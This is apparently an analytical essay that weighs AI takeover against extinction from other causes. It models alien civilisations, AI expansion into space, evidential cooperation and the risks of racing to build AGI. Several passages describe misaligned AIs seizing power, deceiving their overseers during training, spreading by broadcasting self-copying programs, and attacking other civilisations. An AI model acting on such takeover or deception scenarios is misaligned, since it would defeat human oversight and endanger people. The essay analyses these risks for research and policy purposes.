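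An AI might also harm aliens who would have had their own galaxies anyway. Comparing m, the AI's value share, with q × s omits this harm, which in the worst cases would outweigh everything else.

### Why other civilisations might resemble ours

Riché's *The Convergent Path to the Stars* (2025) argues that the aliens who matter most are those whose descendants take the most space, and that they come from a small part of the enormous range of imaginable minds. Their ancestors had to win a series of contests. Life made of carbon and water probably wins the first, because its ingredients are common and versatile. It needs a planet of the right size, since a small one loses its air and its crust stops moving, while a very large one has crushing gravity and may have an atmosphere too thick for sunlight. The first species to build a civilisation is then likely to be social, to live on land and to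 be unusually good at learning from others. Later contests between regions, states and companies leave a few individuals, perhaps ten or perhaps ten thousand on Earth, with most of the influence over the first superintelligent AIs.

Evolution could also give these aliens some familiar feelings and habits. Animals that enjoy food and dislike injury survive better. Animals that help relatives, return favours and care about their reputations can do better than loners. Any large society has to deal with cheats and with agents who might betray the people they work for, which favours honesty and fair punishment. Civilisations that cannot cooperate are more likely to destroy themselves before they reach other stars.

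This is a good reason to expect aliens to have rules for living with one another, but a weaker reason to expect them to be kind to anyone else. The Romans, for example, kept contracts and loved their children, but also paid to watch prisoners die. The contests also reward ambition, and Riché expects the winners on Earth to be people who seek power or status. Riché acknowledges that the post does not review the arguments against similarity.

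Riché quantifies the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis by guessing that other spacefaring civilisations would create 95% to 99% as much value per unit of resources as one from Earth. This narrow range comes mostly from ignorance. If you know nothing about two sealed envelopes, you should value them equally, even though one may contain a thousand times as much money as the other. Similarly, we know very little about how a species' character affects what its descendants do with galaxies billions of years later, so we have little reason to expect more value from a civilisation from Earth.

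Riché is 80% confident that the true figure lies in a much wider range, between 25% and 200%, so aliens might do a quarter as well as a civilisation from Earth or twice as well. Riché called this guess speculative, having spent about a hundred hours on the question. *Parfit Singer Aliens* similarly argues that even discovering alien life would not give us enough data to expect humans to be far from average. The 95% to 99% figure is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about aliens, but it is not evidence about them.

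### Aliens could lose control of their AI too

The 95% to 99% is also not a value for s, because Riché compares aliens with whatever civilisation comes from Earth, which a misaligned AI might be running. A value share is measured against a future under human control. If humanity has an even chance of keeping control, and aliens are just like us, only half of alien civilisations will stay under alien control.

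Let x be the fraction of alien-settled space that misaligned AIs hold, and let g be the value share of what aliens do when they keep control. If their misaligned AIs are about as good or bad as ours, then

s = (1 − x) × g + x × m

and aliens do better than our AI by

s − m = (1 − x) × (g − m)

If aliens also fail to align their AIs, the gap between extinction and an AI takeover narrows, but it cannot reverse unless their AIs are worse than ours. Riché makes the same point in a reply to a reader who thought that releasing a misaligned AI was much like letting another civilisation take over. The other civilisation may still align its AI, whereas a takeover on Earth means that we have failed to align ours.

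However, the gap may be tiny. Suppose that 99% of civilisations lose control of their AIs, that those AIs do nothing worthwhile, and that the remaining civilisations do as well as people would. Then s is 0.01, and displacement hardly matters. Anyone who is almost certain that humanity will lose control, and thinks humanity is typical, should expect other species' misaligned AIs to fill most of the universe.

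Soares is very pessimistic about humanity but does not think it is typical of technologically advanced species. His wild guess is that a third of them accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. Some may be smarter than we are or better at working together, and a species with a hive mind might feel no need to rush. He offers little argument for this beyond a general sense that the problem is "hard but not that hard".

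Failed civilisations may also hold less space than you would expect from their number. Suppose four of twelve alien species lose control of their AIs, and only half of those AIs ever leave home, as Riché assumes for ours. Then ten civilisations spread, two of them run by misaligned AIs, so x is 0.2 rather than one third.

### An alien or an AI that learned from us?

In an online discussion with Barnett, Greenblatt guessed that handing the universe to aliens would keep 50% to 90% of the value of human control, and that AIs that took over would achieve 10% to 30%. He rated aliens below humans mainly because they might be sadistic or lack empathy. He had little confidence in these views.

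Barnett found this ranking bizarre because AIs learn from human writing and people will try hard to give them good values, while aliens will have had no contact with us. He thought it very unlikely that AIs would resemble us less than aliens would, and aliens might also build AIs and redesign themselves. He estimated that unaligned AIs would have 15% of the value of aligned ones if both were built immediately. This is within Greenblatt's range, so the two disagree mainly about aliens.

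Greenblatt replied that AIs that seize power are not typical AIs. He gave the example of an AI that reads low-quality text for the equivalent of 100 million years and is then rewarded in training for tricking its overseers. He expected the typical case to be somewhat better than that. He also felt that aliens are in roughly our position, as evolved creatures deciding what to do with a universe, so it would be reasonable to swap places with them.

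Greenblatt compares three societies to argue that this is not just a preference for biological beings. The first consists of people much like us. The second consists of people who are like us except that their only final goal, forever, is to make paperclips. The third consists of very strange aliens who have something like our ideas of happiness and morality and are about as altruistic as we are. He would be almost equally happy to see the first or third in control, and quite unhappy with the second. If the aliens were considerably more altruistic than people, he would prefer them.

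The comparison shows that Soares doesn't favour humans just for being human, but it doesn't show how many aliens belong to the third kind. He expects evolution to produce them more often than AI training does, because similar pressures shaped aliens and humans, whereas developers train an AI to do well at tasks they have chosen. This argument was stronger when people imagined AIs that learned mostly from games. A language model starts with detailed human concepts of love and fairness, which an alien might lack. But a model can learn those concepts without caring about them, while an animal that raises young in a group probably has to care about others.

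Sharing our concerns can also make aliens worse. A paperclip maker has no interest in pain, but an alien that understands joy and suffering as we do might enjoy causing either. Soares therefore expects both the best and the worst non-human futures to come from conscious aliens. He guesses that the most common kind of alien would produce neither, and would have a culture and history that we would find fascinating but no experiences. He thinks people might, on reflection, prefer a universe with such aliens to an empty one. Someone who thinks that only experience counts would value the two equally, and would need a lower s.

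With middle values from Greenblatt's ranges, g is 0.7 and m is 0.2. If x is 0.2, then

s = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6

Takeover is then worse than ordinary extinction if the chance that others use the space is above one in three. That threshold falls to about 14% with his most favourable figures for aliens and least favourable for AI, and rises to about 65% with the opposite choices. (This takes his figure for aliens to describe those who keep control of their AI.)

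### Three kinds of harm

An AI that reaches an empty galaxy first deprives civilisations that would have arrived later of the chance to use it, though there are no inhabitants to harm. The product q × s measures this lost opportunity.

An AI could also stop young species from developing. It might dismantle a planet whose oceans contain only microbes, preventing the animals and cities that would have appeared there two billion years later. Or it might use a planet as raw material even though alien people already live there, herding animals and telling stories. Someone with a person-affecting view may see no loss in the first case, but the second still matters to them because it involves killing.

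The third possibility is that the AI attacks civilisations that already hold many star systems. In Finnveden's simulation, aliens reach 95 of every hundred galaxies before anything from Earth could, which leaves five for a civilisation from here. Suppose the AI creates nothing of value in those five, then overruns ten of the aliens' galaxies, which had a value share of 0.5 each. It destroys as much value as people would have created in the five galaxies, so its value share is −1. This takeover loses twice as much as extinction would if the five galaxies stayed empty.

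This example assumes that an attacker can win. A planet is easy to damage, since a one-kilogram projectile at 90% of the speed of light carries as much energy as 28 million tonnes of TNT. But a civilisation spread across a galaxy can draw on billions of stars and would survive the loss of any one place, while an attacker has to bring everything with it.

Distance helps the defender too. Soares expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light years away. If they could see an attack launched from that distance at 90% of the speed of light, they would have about 11 million years to prepare before it arrived. At 99.99% of the speed of light, they would still have 10,000 years. The warning would be shorter once the two civilisations had expanded to share a border.

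If defence is easier than attack, the AI keeps whatever it reaches first, and displacement loses as much value as the earlier calculations assume. Established civilisations are fairly safe from it. If attack is easier, they are in danger, but so is the AI, because it would hold a small territory among neighbours that had reached most of the other galaxies first. An AI is therefore unlikely both to keep its own galaxies for ever and to overrun everyone else's. Young species are in danger either way, because they have one planet and cannot protect it.

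Instead of sending ships, an AI could broadcast a signal containing a program, and aliens careless enough to run it might build a copy of the AI on their own planet. Such a signal would be extremely faint at these distances. Older civilisations would presumably know better than to run the program, so young ones would again be most at risk.

### Why an AI might trade instead

Even an AI that cared nothing for aliens could prefer a deal to a war. For example, it and an alien civilisation might both want the same hundred galaxies. If each had an even chance of winning a war that would ruin thirty of the galaxies, fighting would give each side 35 on average, while an equal split would give each 50. Both sides would do better with any split that gave each more than 35 than they would by fighting.

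Soares expects bargains of this sort because, by the time two civilisations meet, both will probably have reached the limits of technology and neither will have an easy way to destroy the other. He thinks many aliens would have killed us if they had found us when we were weak, but would trade peacefully with an equal.

Bargaining can still go wrong. Each side may try to commit first to accepting no less than 80 galaxies, hoping the other will give way. If both succeed, no division can satisfy them. *Implications of ECL* (Finnveden, 2023) describes premature commitments as a gamble that may win a better bargaining position but risks leaving everyone worse off. An AI that had taken over by deception might also struggle to convince aliens that it would keep its word.

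Trade protects only those who have something to offer or someone to bargain for them. Soares imagines a harmless young species on a planet inside the territory of ruthless ant-like aliens, and thinks humanity should pay the ants to leave the species alone. Aliens might similarly offer to pay an AI from Earth to spare such a species. If the AI expected such offers, it would have a reason to leave inhabited planets alone, much as the prospect of payment from aliens might lead it to spare people.

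### Would the AI expand at all?

These harms would not reach far if the AI stayed on Earth. The usual reason to expect it to expand is that matter and energy help with nearly any goal. An AI would need metal to make paperclips and computers to prove theorems. Even an AI with no goals outside the solar system might send probes to other stars to stop rivals from arising there.

But some misaligned AIs might not outlast the people they destroy. Intellectual work may be enough to cause extinction, and AI will probably master it before it can do the manual work of running mines, factories and power stations. An early, clumsy takeover could therefore be as deadly for people as a later one, but much less harmful to aliens. Riché thinks it possible, though unlikely, that work that stops weak misaligned AIs without making later, stronger ones safer would do harm overall, because people would survive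 long enough to build an AI that spreads.

The AI might also be impatient. Suppose that it values each year 1% less than the year before. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so nothing could arrive there for at least 2.5 million years, and the AI would multiply the value of whatever it did there by

0.99^2,500,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁹⁰⁰

The AI would have no reason to send anything to Andromeda for the galaxy's own sake, but it might still settle nearby stars, which it could reach within decades.

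An AI that does not expand into space this century could still do so later. Greenblatt notes that starting a year earlier adds only about one part in ten billion to the resources a civilisation can reach. Waiting a million years would therefore lose about one part in ten thousand of those resources. To leave the galaxies to others, the AI and all its successors would have to refrain from expanding for billions of years.

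For none of the AIs to expand into space, they would also all have to agree to stay. If ten independent groups of AIs survived the takeover, and each had a 20% chance of ever setting out, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A single AI with firm control could forbid expansion, so the need for agreement matters most when many AIs share power. Riché's 50% is plausible for all misaligned AIs that destroy humanity, since some of them break down. The chance should be considerably higher for those that last.

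### Why care about aliens whose values we don't share?

So far, s has depended on whether what aliens do is good by our standards. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, an idea Caspar Oesterheld introduced in 2017, gives us a reason to count their interests even if we see no value in what they want.

Suppose that we can give up one unit of something we care about and create three units of what some distant aliens care about, and that they can do the same for us. No message can pass between us. But if they reason much as we do, our decision to help them is evidence that they will decide to help us. If it raises the chance that they do by c, our average gain is

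3c − 1

so helping is worthwhile when c is above one third. We don't cause them to help, which is why causal decision theorists reject the argument. Anyone who accepts evidential decision theory can take it seriously, provided that the universe is large enough to contain such aliens and that they care what happens in parts of it they will never reach.

Finnveden applies this to the choice between preventing takeover and preventing other causes of extinction. Suppose a distant civilisation shifts some effort from other causes to takeover. Its risk of takeover falls by 0.1 percentage points and its risk of ordinary extinction rises by 0.1001, so its total risk is slightly higher. But in one case in a thousand, it now leaves its neighbours empty space instead of space that an AI controls. If those neighbours share our values, we should be glad of that, and making the same choice ourselves gives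 us evidence that other civilisations make it too.

The effect has limits. Finnveden would be surprised if the argument gave random aliens more than half the weight of our own values, because our decisions are better evidence about beings who are more like us. He also relies on his older estimate that aliens would never take about a third of the space that we would reach first. Together, these limits mean that extinction would still lose at least two thirds of the future's value:

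1 − 0.5 × 2/3 ≈ 0.67

That assumes we would otherwise see no value in what aliens do. Finnveden concludes that work to prevent ordinary extinction is unlikely to lose more than half its importance.

He sees more promise in influencing how a misaligned AI would treat others. Developers might make AIs more inclined to look for deals that benefit both sides, hoping this inclination would survive even if the rest of the training failed. Cooperation with distant aliens could multiply the value of this work by about 1.5 to 10.

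Bostrom reaches a related view for different reasons in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. He thinks humanity is probably not alone, and that the preferences and agreements of far more powerful beings may already dominate the universe. These beings might be civilisations the size of galaxies, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation or a god. He suggests we approach the creation of AI with humility. This is sensible advice if such beings exist, but we would have to guess what they want.

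The same reasoning might also support respecting the goals of misaligned AIs. There may be many of them in a large universe, and some might also reason that their choices are evidence about ours. If so, a takeover on Earth would be slightly less bad, because the AI would achieve its goals. Finnveden considers this more speculative, since an AI's mind and situation probably differ from ours more than an alien's do, and many AIs may not care about distant places. To the extent that the argument works, it offsets part of the extra weight on aliens and narrows the gap between takeover and extinction.

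## What the estimates add up to

Anyone who judges by the total value of the far future can use five numbers to work out whether a takeover is worse than ordinary extinction. Of the four introduced earlier, q is the share of the galaxies humanity left behind that others would use, s and m are the value shares of what those others and a misaligned AI would do there, and e is the chance that the AI expands into space. The fifth, h, is any further harm the AI does to others, such as destroying young species or attacking established civilisations.

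The model that combines them is this report's own arithmetic, not a published result. Ordinary extinction is worth q × s, as before, and takeover is now worth

e × m + (1 − e) × q × s − h

If h is zero, s is positive and the AI has any chance of expanding, takeover is worse exactly when

q > m / s

For example, if the AI would create a third as much value as aliens would from the same amount of space, takeover is worse than extinction from other causes when aliens would otherwise use more than a third of the space the AI would take.

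### Three cases

In these cases the AI is certain to expand and does no further harm.

| Case | q | s | m | Ordinary extinction | Takeover | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens as good as people, worthless AI | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderately good aliens and AI, crowded universe | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| The same, nearly empty universe | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.29 |

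In the first case, from the online discussion of the hundred galaxies, the respondent who assumed that whoever reaches a galaxy first can defend it concluded that preventing such a takeover would be about three times as good as preventing extinction. This is because extinction would lose 0.3 of the human future's value and takeover would lose all of it (1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3).

That multiple is very sensitive to q. It rises from 1.4 to 20 as q goes from 0.3 to 0.95, Finnveden's range, because the loss from takeover stays the same while the loss from extinction, which it is divided by, shrinks from 0.7 to 0.05. If aliens are worth only 0.7, the multiple at the top of the range is 3 instead of 20.

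The second case uses the middle of Greenblatt's ranges for aliens and AI. Takeover is still worse, but it loses only about 1.6 times as much as extinction (0.8 against 0.51). The case assumes that aliens always keep control of their own AI. In the earlier example, allowing for some failures lowered s to 0.6, which raises the break-even point to one in three.

In the third case, changing only q reverses the order. Two people who agree about how good aliens and AIs are likely to be could still rank the disasters differently if only one of them accepts the self-indication assumption. A chance that the AI stays on Earth would narrow both gaps without changing either order.

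Soares's guesses imply a much lower break-even point. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, he imagines that humanity somehow never builds superintelligence. He gives a 50% chance that aliens eventually overrun us, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does, and a 20% chance that we keep our part of the universe. If the same neighbours would arrive after a pandemic had wiped us out, q is 0.8. If aliens in control achieve 0.7 and misaligned AIs, theirs or ours, achieve 0.01, then extinction scores 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.01, about 0.35, and takeover scores 0.01. Takeover would be worse even if others used only 3% of the space.

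All of this requires s to be positive. In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, Finnveden calculated how much the value of preventing ordinary extinction depends on aliens, using a q of 0.64. Compared with a case where the aliens' activities are worth nothing, preventing extinction is worth 36% as much if aliens do as well as a civilisation from Earth, about 70% as much if they do half as well, and 1.64 times as much if they do as much harm as we would do good. In that last case, an AI that filled the galaxies with paperclips would be better than a pandemic that killed everyone, because the paperclips would be harmless and the AI would keep cruel aliens out.

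In the third case, takeover is better than extinction by 0.13, so it becomes worse if h, the further harm to others, is above 0.13. In the earlier example of an AI that overran ten alien galaxies, h was 1, so a 15% chance of harm on that scale would be enough to make takeover worse.

Crediting extinction with what aliens do may seem odd, and *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from Forethought, avoids it by measuring a future by the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. On that scale, extinction is 0 by definition. In the first case, human control is worth 0.3 and takeover −0.7. The ranking is the same, but it is easier to see that an AI that creates nothing of value still does damage by preventing the good that aliens would have done.

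*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) also disputes that nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible, partly because different groups may divide the resources. An m of 0.2 could represent either a one-in-five chance that the AI does as well as people would, or an AI that makes paperclips in four fifths of its galaxies and leaves the rest to people.

### Riché's model

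Riché's 2025 series built a similar model to compare ways of spending effort. It starts from the "Existence Neutrality Hypothesis", that little value is lost if no spacefaring civilisation ever comes from Earth. The expected value of the future is

U = S × A + (1 − S) × C

S is the chance that a spacefaring civilisation starts from Earth, whoever runs it (S is unrelated to the value share s). A is the chance that such a civilisation is aligned if it starts. C is the value that aliens would achieve in its place if it doesn't start. An aligned civilisation is worth 1 and a misaligned one 0.

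In Riché's optimistic case, humanity has a 50% chance of aligning its AI, and an aligned civilisation is certain to settle space. A misaligned AI has a 50% chance of settling space. S is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, and A is 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.67.

To get C, Riché multiplies 84%, the share of resources that others would recover, by 90%, a cautious version of the guess in *The Convergent Path to the Stars* about how well others would use those resources. The product is about 0.75. Aliens are as likely as we are to end up misaligned, so C is 0.75 × 0.67, or 0.5. In the notation of the three cases, q is 0.84, s is 0.6 and m is 0.

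The scores below show how much U rises for each unit of probability that somebody manages to shift.

| What the effort achieves | Formula | Others would recover 75% of the value | Nobody else would use the space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less risk of ordinary extinction | A − C | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Less risk that a misaligned AI expands | C | 0.50 | 0 |
| A better chance that a civilisation leaving Earth is aligned | 1 | 1 | 1 |

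Cutting the risk of ordinary extinction by one percentage point adds 0.0017 to the value of the future. Moving one percentage point of probability from "a misaligned AI expands" to "a misaligned AI does not expand" adds 0.005, about three times as much.

The second of these gains, which comes from stopping the AI from expanding, exists only if somebody better would then use the space. If nobody would, the galaxies are worth nothing whether the AI turns them into something worthless or leaves them empty.

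Preventing extinction scores only 0.67 even without aliens, because the people it saves may later lose control of their AI. The three cases leave out this risk because they compare each disaster with a future in which people stay in control. Someone deciding whether to fund pandemic prevention has to account for it.

These scores omit Riché's adjustment, which treats probabilities near 50% as easier to shift than those near 0% or 100%. With it, the scores in the 75% column become 0.03, 0.12 and 0.22, in the same order. Neither version includes the cost of each kind of work. Developers know a lot about making vaccines, but nobody has shown how to give an AI a preference for staying at home that would survive if the rest of its training failed.

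The result also depends heavily on the inputs. In Riché's pessimistic case, humanity has a 1% chance of aligning its AI, and aliens have no better chance with theirs. C is then about 0.015, because other misaligned AIs would fill most of the space anyway. Reducing ordinary extinction scores 0.005 and keeping a misaligned AI from spreading into space scores 0.015, while raising the chance of alignment still scores 1.

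Riché's 84% also depends on counting the choices of our exact copies. Riché's low estimate for direct effects is 1%. Using that figure lowers C in the optimistic case to 0.006, which makes keeping the AI at home almost pointless.

The estimates also depend on the assumption that every misaligned AI achieves zero value. If such AIs, both ours and the aliens', achieve a value of 0.2 instead, C rises to 0.55 in the optimistic case, and keeping our AI at home gains 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35. If nobody else would come, keeping it at home loses 0.2.

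### What the arithmetic leaves out

*People alive now.* The formulas contain only what happens across the galaxies. Greenblatt's guess in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* was that half of humanity would die in an average takeover, whereas everyone dies in ordinary extinction. Suppose somebody gives a weight w to the share of people who survive, and the remaining weight to the far future. In the second case, extinction scores

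(1 − w) × 0.49

and takeover scores

w × 0.5 + (1 − w) × 0.2

Takeover becomes the less bad outcome once w is above about 37%, provided that the survivors' lives are worth living.

*Suffering.* An average m of 0.2 may leave out a small chance of something terrible. In the third case, suppose there is an 11% chance that the AI's future is as bad as the human future would have been good, and that m is 0.2 otherwise. The average falls to about 0.068, just below the 0.07 for extinction. For people who give extra weight to suffering, a smaller chance would be enough to make takeover worse than extinction.

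*A new species on Earth.* This would raise q. If aliens would use a tenth of the space, and a new species had a 21% chance of evolving and settling all of it, the combined figure would be

1 − 0.9 × 0.79 ≈ 0.29

which is about the break-even point. The formula for takeover also ignores the possibility that an AI that stayed on Earth would keep the new species from evolving. In this example, with s at 0.7, the pandemic would score about 0.20 and the stay-at-home AI only 0.07.

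*Limits on value.* In the formulas, twice as many galaxies used equally well are worth twice as much. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers a view on which value rises with total wellbeing but never passes an upper limit. Suppose a single galaxy of happy people achieves 99% of the maximum. If an AI took four billion galaxies and left people one, the value share would then be about 0.99 instead of one four-billionth. If the happiness of distant aliens counts towards the same limit, the universe may already be close to it, and neither disaster would reduce value much.

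*Correlated uncertainty.* Multiplying an average q by an average s is correct only if the two are unrelated. Suppose a crowded universe, with q at 0.7, tends to contain ruthless civilisations with an s of 0.2, while a sparse one, with q at 0.1, contains gentle ones with an s of 1. If the two universes are equally likely, the averages are 0.4 and 0.6, and their product is 0.24. But the true average value of extinction is

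0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.12

When m is 0.2, takeover comes out worse than extinction under the shortcut but less bad than extinction under the correct calculation. If the crowded universe were the gentle one, the true average would be 0.36. The values of s and m may also be linked, because anything that makes minds in general turn out well would raise both.

### Averaging over q

For someone unsure whether the universe is crowded, the answer depends on how likely that is. One could argue that any chance of aliens counts against takeover, because they can only make extinction less bad, or that the chance we are alone counts in favour of takeover, because the AI's civilisation would then be the only one. Extinction is better by 0.29 in the second case, where the universe is crowded, and takeover is better by 0.13 in the third, where we are alone. With the same s and m in both cases,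 takeover is worse on average if the chance of a crowded universe is above 31%.

However, a civilisation from Earth would get far fewer galaxies in a crowded universe. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. In one, Earth would get all four billion reachable galaxies and nobody else would ever come. In the other, it would get half a per cent of them, or 20 million, and others would use all 20 million if we were gone. The simple average of q is 0.5. But nearly all the galaxies at stake are in the empty universe, and the average for each galaxy is

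20 million / (4,000 million + 20 million) ≈ 0.005

By that measure, takeover is less bad than extinction if the AI's future is worth even a hundredth of what the aliens would achieve.

By contrast, the self-indication assumption raises q, as does counting our copies' choices. If the crowded universe contains 200 times as many copies of us, the two effects cancel and q is back at 0.5. With ten thousand times as many copies, q is 0.98. Finnveden's 70% already includes both effects. The 50:50 split between rival rules that gave a q of 0.4 did not weight the two possibilities by galaxies, so it may overstate how much the crowded universe matters to someone who cares about total value.

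Riché argues in *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84% of Our Cosmic Resources* that the less certain we are about how common civilisations are, the more likely it is that others would use the space. The argument requires counting copies and a range of possibilities that includes about one civilisation per reachable universe. If copies aren't counted, a wider range also gives more weight to empty universes, which contain most of the galaxies at stake.

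Riché adds that someone unsure whether to follow causal or evidential decision theory should act almost entirely on the evidential one, because under it each choice counts for all of our copies at once. With this approach, the theory with the largest stakes determines the choice even if it is probably false. Someone who instead gave each theory influence in proportion to its probability could end up on either side of the break-even point.

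## What the ranking means for a race to build advanced AI

Governments and companies have to decide how fast to build AI before anyone has settled which disaster would be worse. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a race as a contest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work. A country is racing if its main aim in AI policy is to build AGI first. It avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. A country that holds back accepts slower progress for the sake of safety.

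If takeover were uniquely bad, that might seem enough to rule out racing. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in an AI race between the United States and China: losing it, provoking a war that might turn nuclear, and losing control of AI, which they write "could be far worse". If we judge outcomes by the total value of the far future, that claim is easy to defend when the comparison is with a typical nuclear war, since the survivors could rebuild, but much harder when it is with a war or pandemic that left nobody alive.

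### What racing can lead to

An AI race could make nuclear war more likely. Rendall and colleagues expect the race to speed up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker state might then automate the decision to launch its missiles, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles or planes, so two countries might go to war because both expected to win.

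A country might also attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues have some doubts, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power's data centres. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which the United States and China might fight over anyway.

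Racing makes takeover more likely by encouraging secrecy and leaving less time and money for safety research. The least cautious developer may determine what happens to everyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials will reason similarly about AI and accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control rather than fall behind. If three countries each took an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one lost control would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the risk of losing control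 of AI close to that figure.

An official could accept a 10% risk of AI takeover without being reckless by their own standards. Suppose they think a takeover would destroy all the value of the human future and permanent rule by a rival would destroy half of it. If the rival would otherwise be certain to win, they should accept any takeover risk below 50% to prevent that. If the rival has only a one in five chance of winning, the limit drops to 10%.

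Even a country that won the race and kept control of its AI might not be safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that people can use an AI for their own purposes only if it is reasonably well aligned, so success at alignment would also let a small group seize power.

### The case for racing

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence first. He expects superintelligence to compress decades of military progress into a few years. In the Gulf War, a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence could be even more decisive, because the leader might find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before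 the rival could launch them.

He also fears what a dictator could do with such power. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could turn against them. Obedient robots would remove that danger, so the dictatorship might never end.

Aschenbrenner thinks a comfortable lead would also make takeover less likely, because a country two years ahead could spend six months making its AI safe, while one only two months ahead would risk losing its lead if it stopped. Once one country was clearly winning, it could offer its rivals a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs if they accepted safety rules. He doubts a treaty would work before then, because if a few months' lead is decisive, each side will be tempted to cheat and will expect the other to do the same. He accepts that the race would create strong incentives to strike first and might end in world war.

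Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the United States won the race, and that an American monopoly could produce an American dictator. They also doubt that the US government would use its lead to work on safety.

More recent arguments for staying ahead also appeal to safety. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) urges democracies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, chiefly by keeping advanced chips out of China. It warns that a close contest would push companies to release models without proper testing, and reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. In September 2026, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and that winning would help address the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

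Supporters of racing can add that researchers may need very capable models in order to learn how to align them. If so, slowing down would also delay safety research.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the choice as supporters of racing see it, using scores whose order matters more than their size. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing therefore scores higher whatever the rival does, even though both countries do better if neither races than if both do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is riskier than this suggests and makes the rival more likely to race. If the danger of takeover pushed the score for a two-way race below 0, a country would do better to let its rival race alone. Rendall and colleagues also think it is far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence.

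### What each course risks

Holding back also has dangers. A rival might carry on and win, or lose control of its AI. The country that held back might also attack the rival in desperation. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise. Slower progress might also delay protection against an engineered pandemic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says attackers currently have the advantage in biology and wants to use AI to help defenders catch up.

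| Catastrophe | How racing could lead to it | How holding back could lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | The country's own AI escapes control, or a rival's does | A less careful rival loses control of its AI |
| Lasting dictatorship | A rival wins, or the country's own leaders misuse their victory | A rival wins |
| Nuclear war | A machine launches missiles, or a rival attacks to avoid losing | The country attacks to stop a rival from winning |
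| Deadly pandemic | AI helps terrorists before defences are ready | Defences that AI could have provided arrive too late |

### Judging by the worst case

Someone who has no idea how likely these outcomes are might compare only the worst outcome of each course. Suppose racing could end in takeover but not in extinction from other causes, while holding back could end in a pandemic that kills everyone but not in takeover. This person should then hold back if takeover is worse than extinction, and race if it is less bad. If the two are equally bad, the courses tie.

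But as the table shows, either course can lead to takeover or to a war or pandemic that might kill everyone. The rule therefore ranks the two courses equally whichever disaster is worst, even if racing makes that disaster a hundred times as likely.

A worldwide and permanent ban on advanced AI would rule out takeover. The worst remaining outcome might be a pandemic that killed everyone, so a cautious person who thought takeover worse than extinction should support the ban. But no country can impose such a ban alone, and Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available computers.

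### When a threefold difference matters

Both courses share a worst case, so the choice has to depend on probabilities. Suppose takeover loses the whole value of the human future. Ordinary extinction might lose just as much. In the most favourable case for displacement, where aliens would make good use of the space, it would lose only about a third as much. The example below uses invented probabilities and leaves out dictatorship for now.

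| | Racing | Holding back, if AI would prevent many pandemics | Holding back, if AI would prevent few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of takeover | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| Chance of ordinary extinction | 1% | 4% | 1.5% |
| Expected loss if the two are equally bad | 0.110 | 0.120 | 0.095 |
| Expected loss if takeover is three times as bad | 0.103 | 0.093 | 0.085 |

If AI would prevent many pandemics, the choice between racing and holding back depends on how bad takeover is compared with extinction. Racing is better if the two are equally bad, and holding back is better if takeover is three times as bad. If AI would prevent few pandemics, holding back is better in both cases.

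More generally, let Δ be the amount by which holding back lowers the chance of takeover, and let ε be the amount by which it raises the chance of ordinary extinction. If extinction loses a fraction x of what takeover loses, holding back is better when

Δ > x × ε

Changing x from 1 to one third therefore changes the choice only if Δ is between ε/3 and ε. In the first comparison, Δ is two percentage points and ε is three, so the choice changes. In the second, ε is only half a point, so the choice stays the same.

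An ε of three points is probably far too high. Even if Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of extinction from engineered disease is right, racing would have to remove nearly all of that risk to reach three points. Amodei also expects AI to keep making destructive attacks easier unless people build countermeasures. If racing makes both takeover and deadly pandemics more likely, holding back is better whichever is worse.

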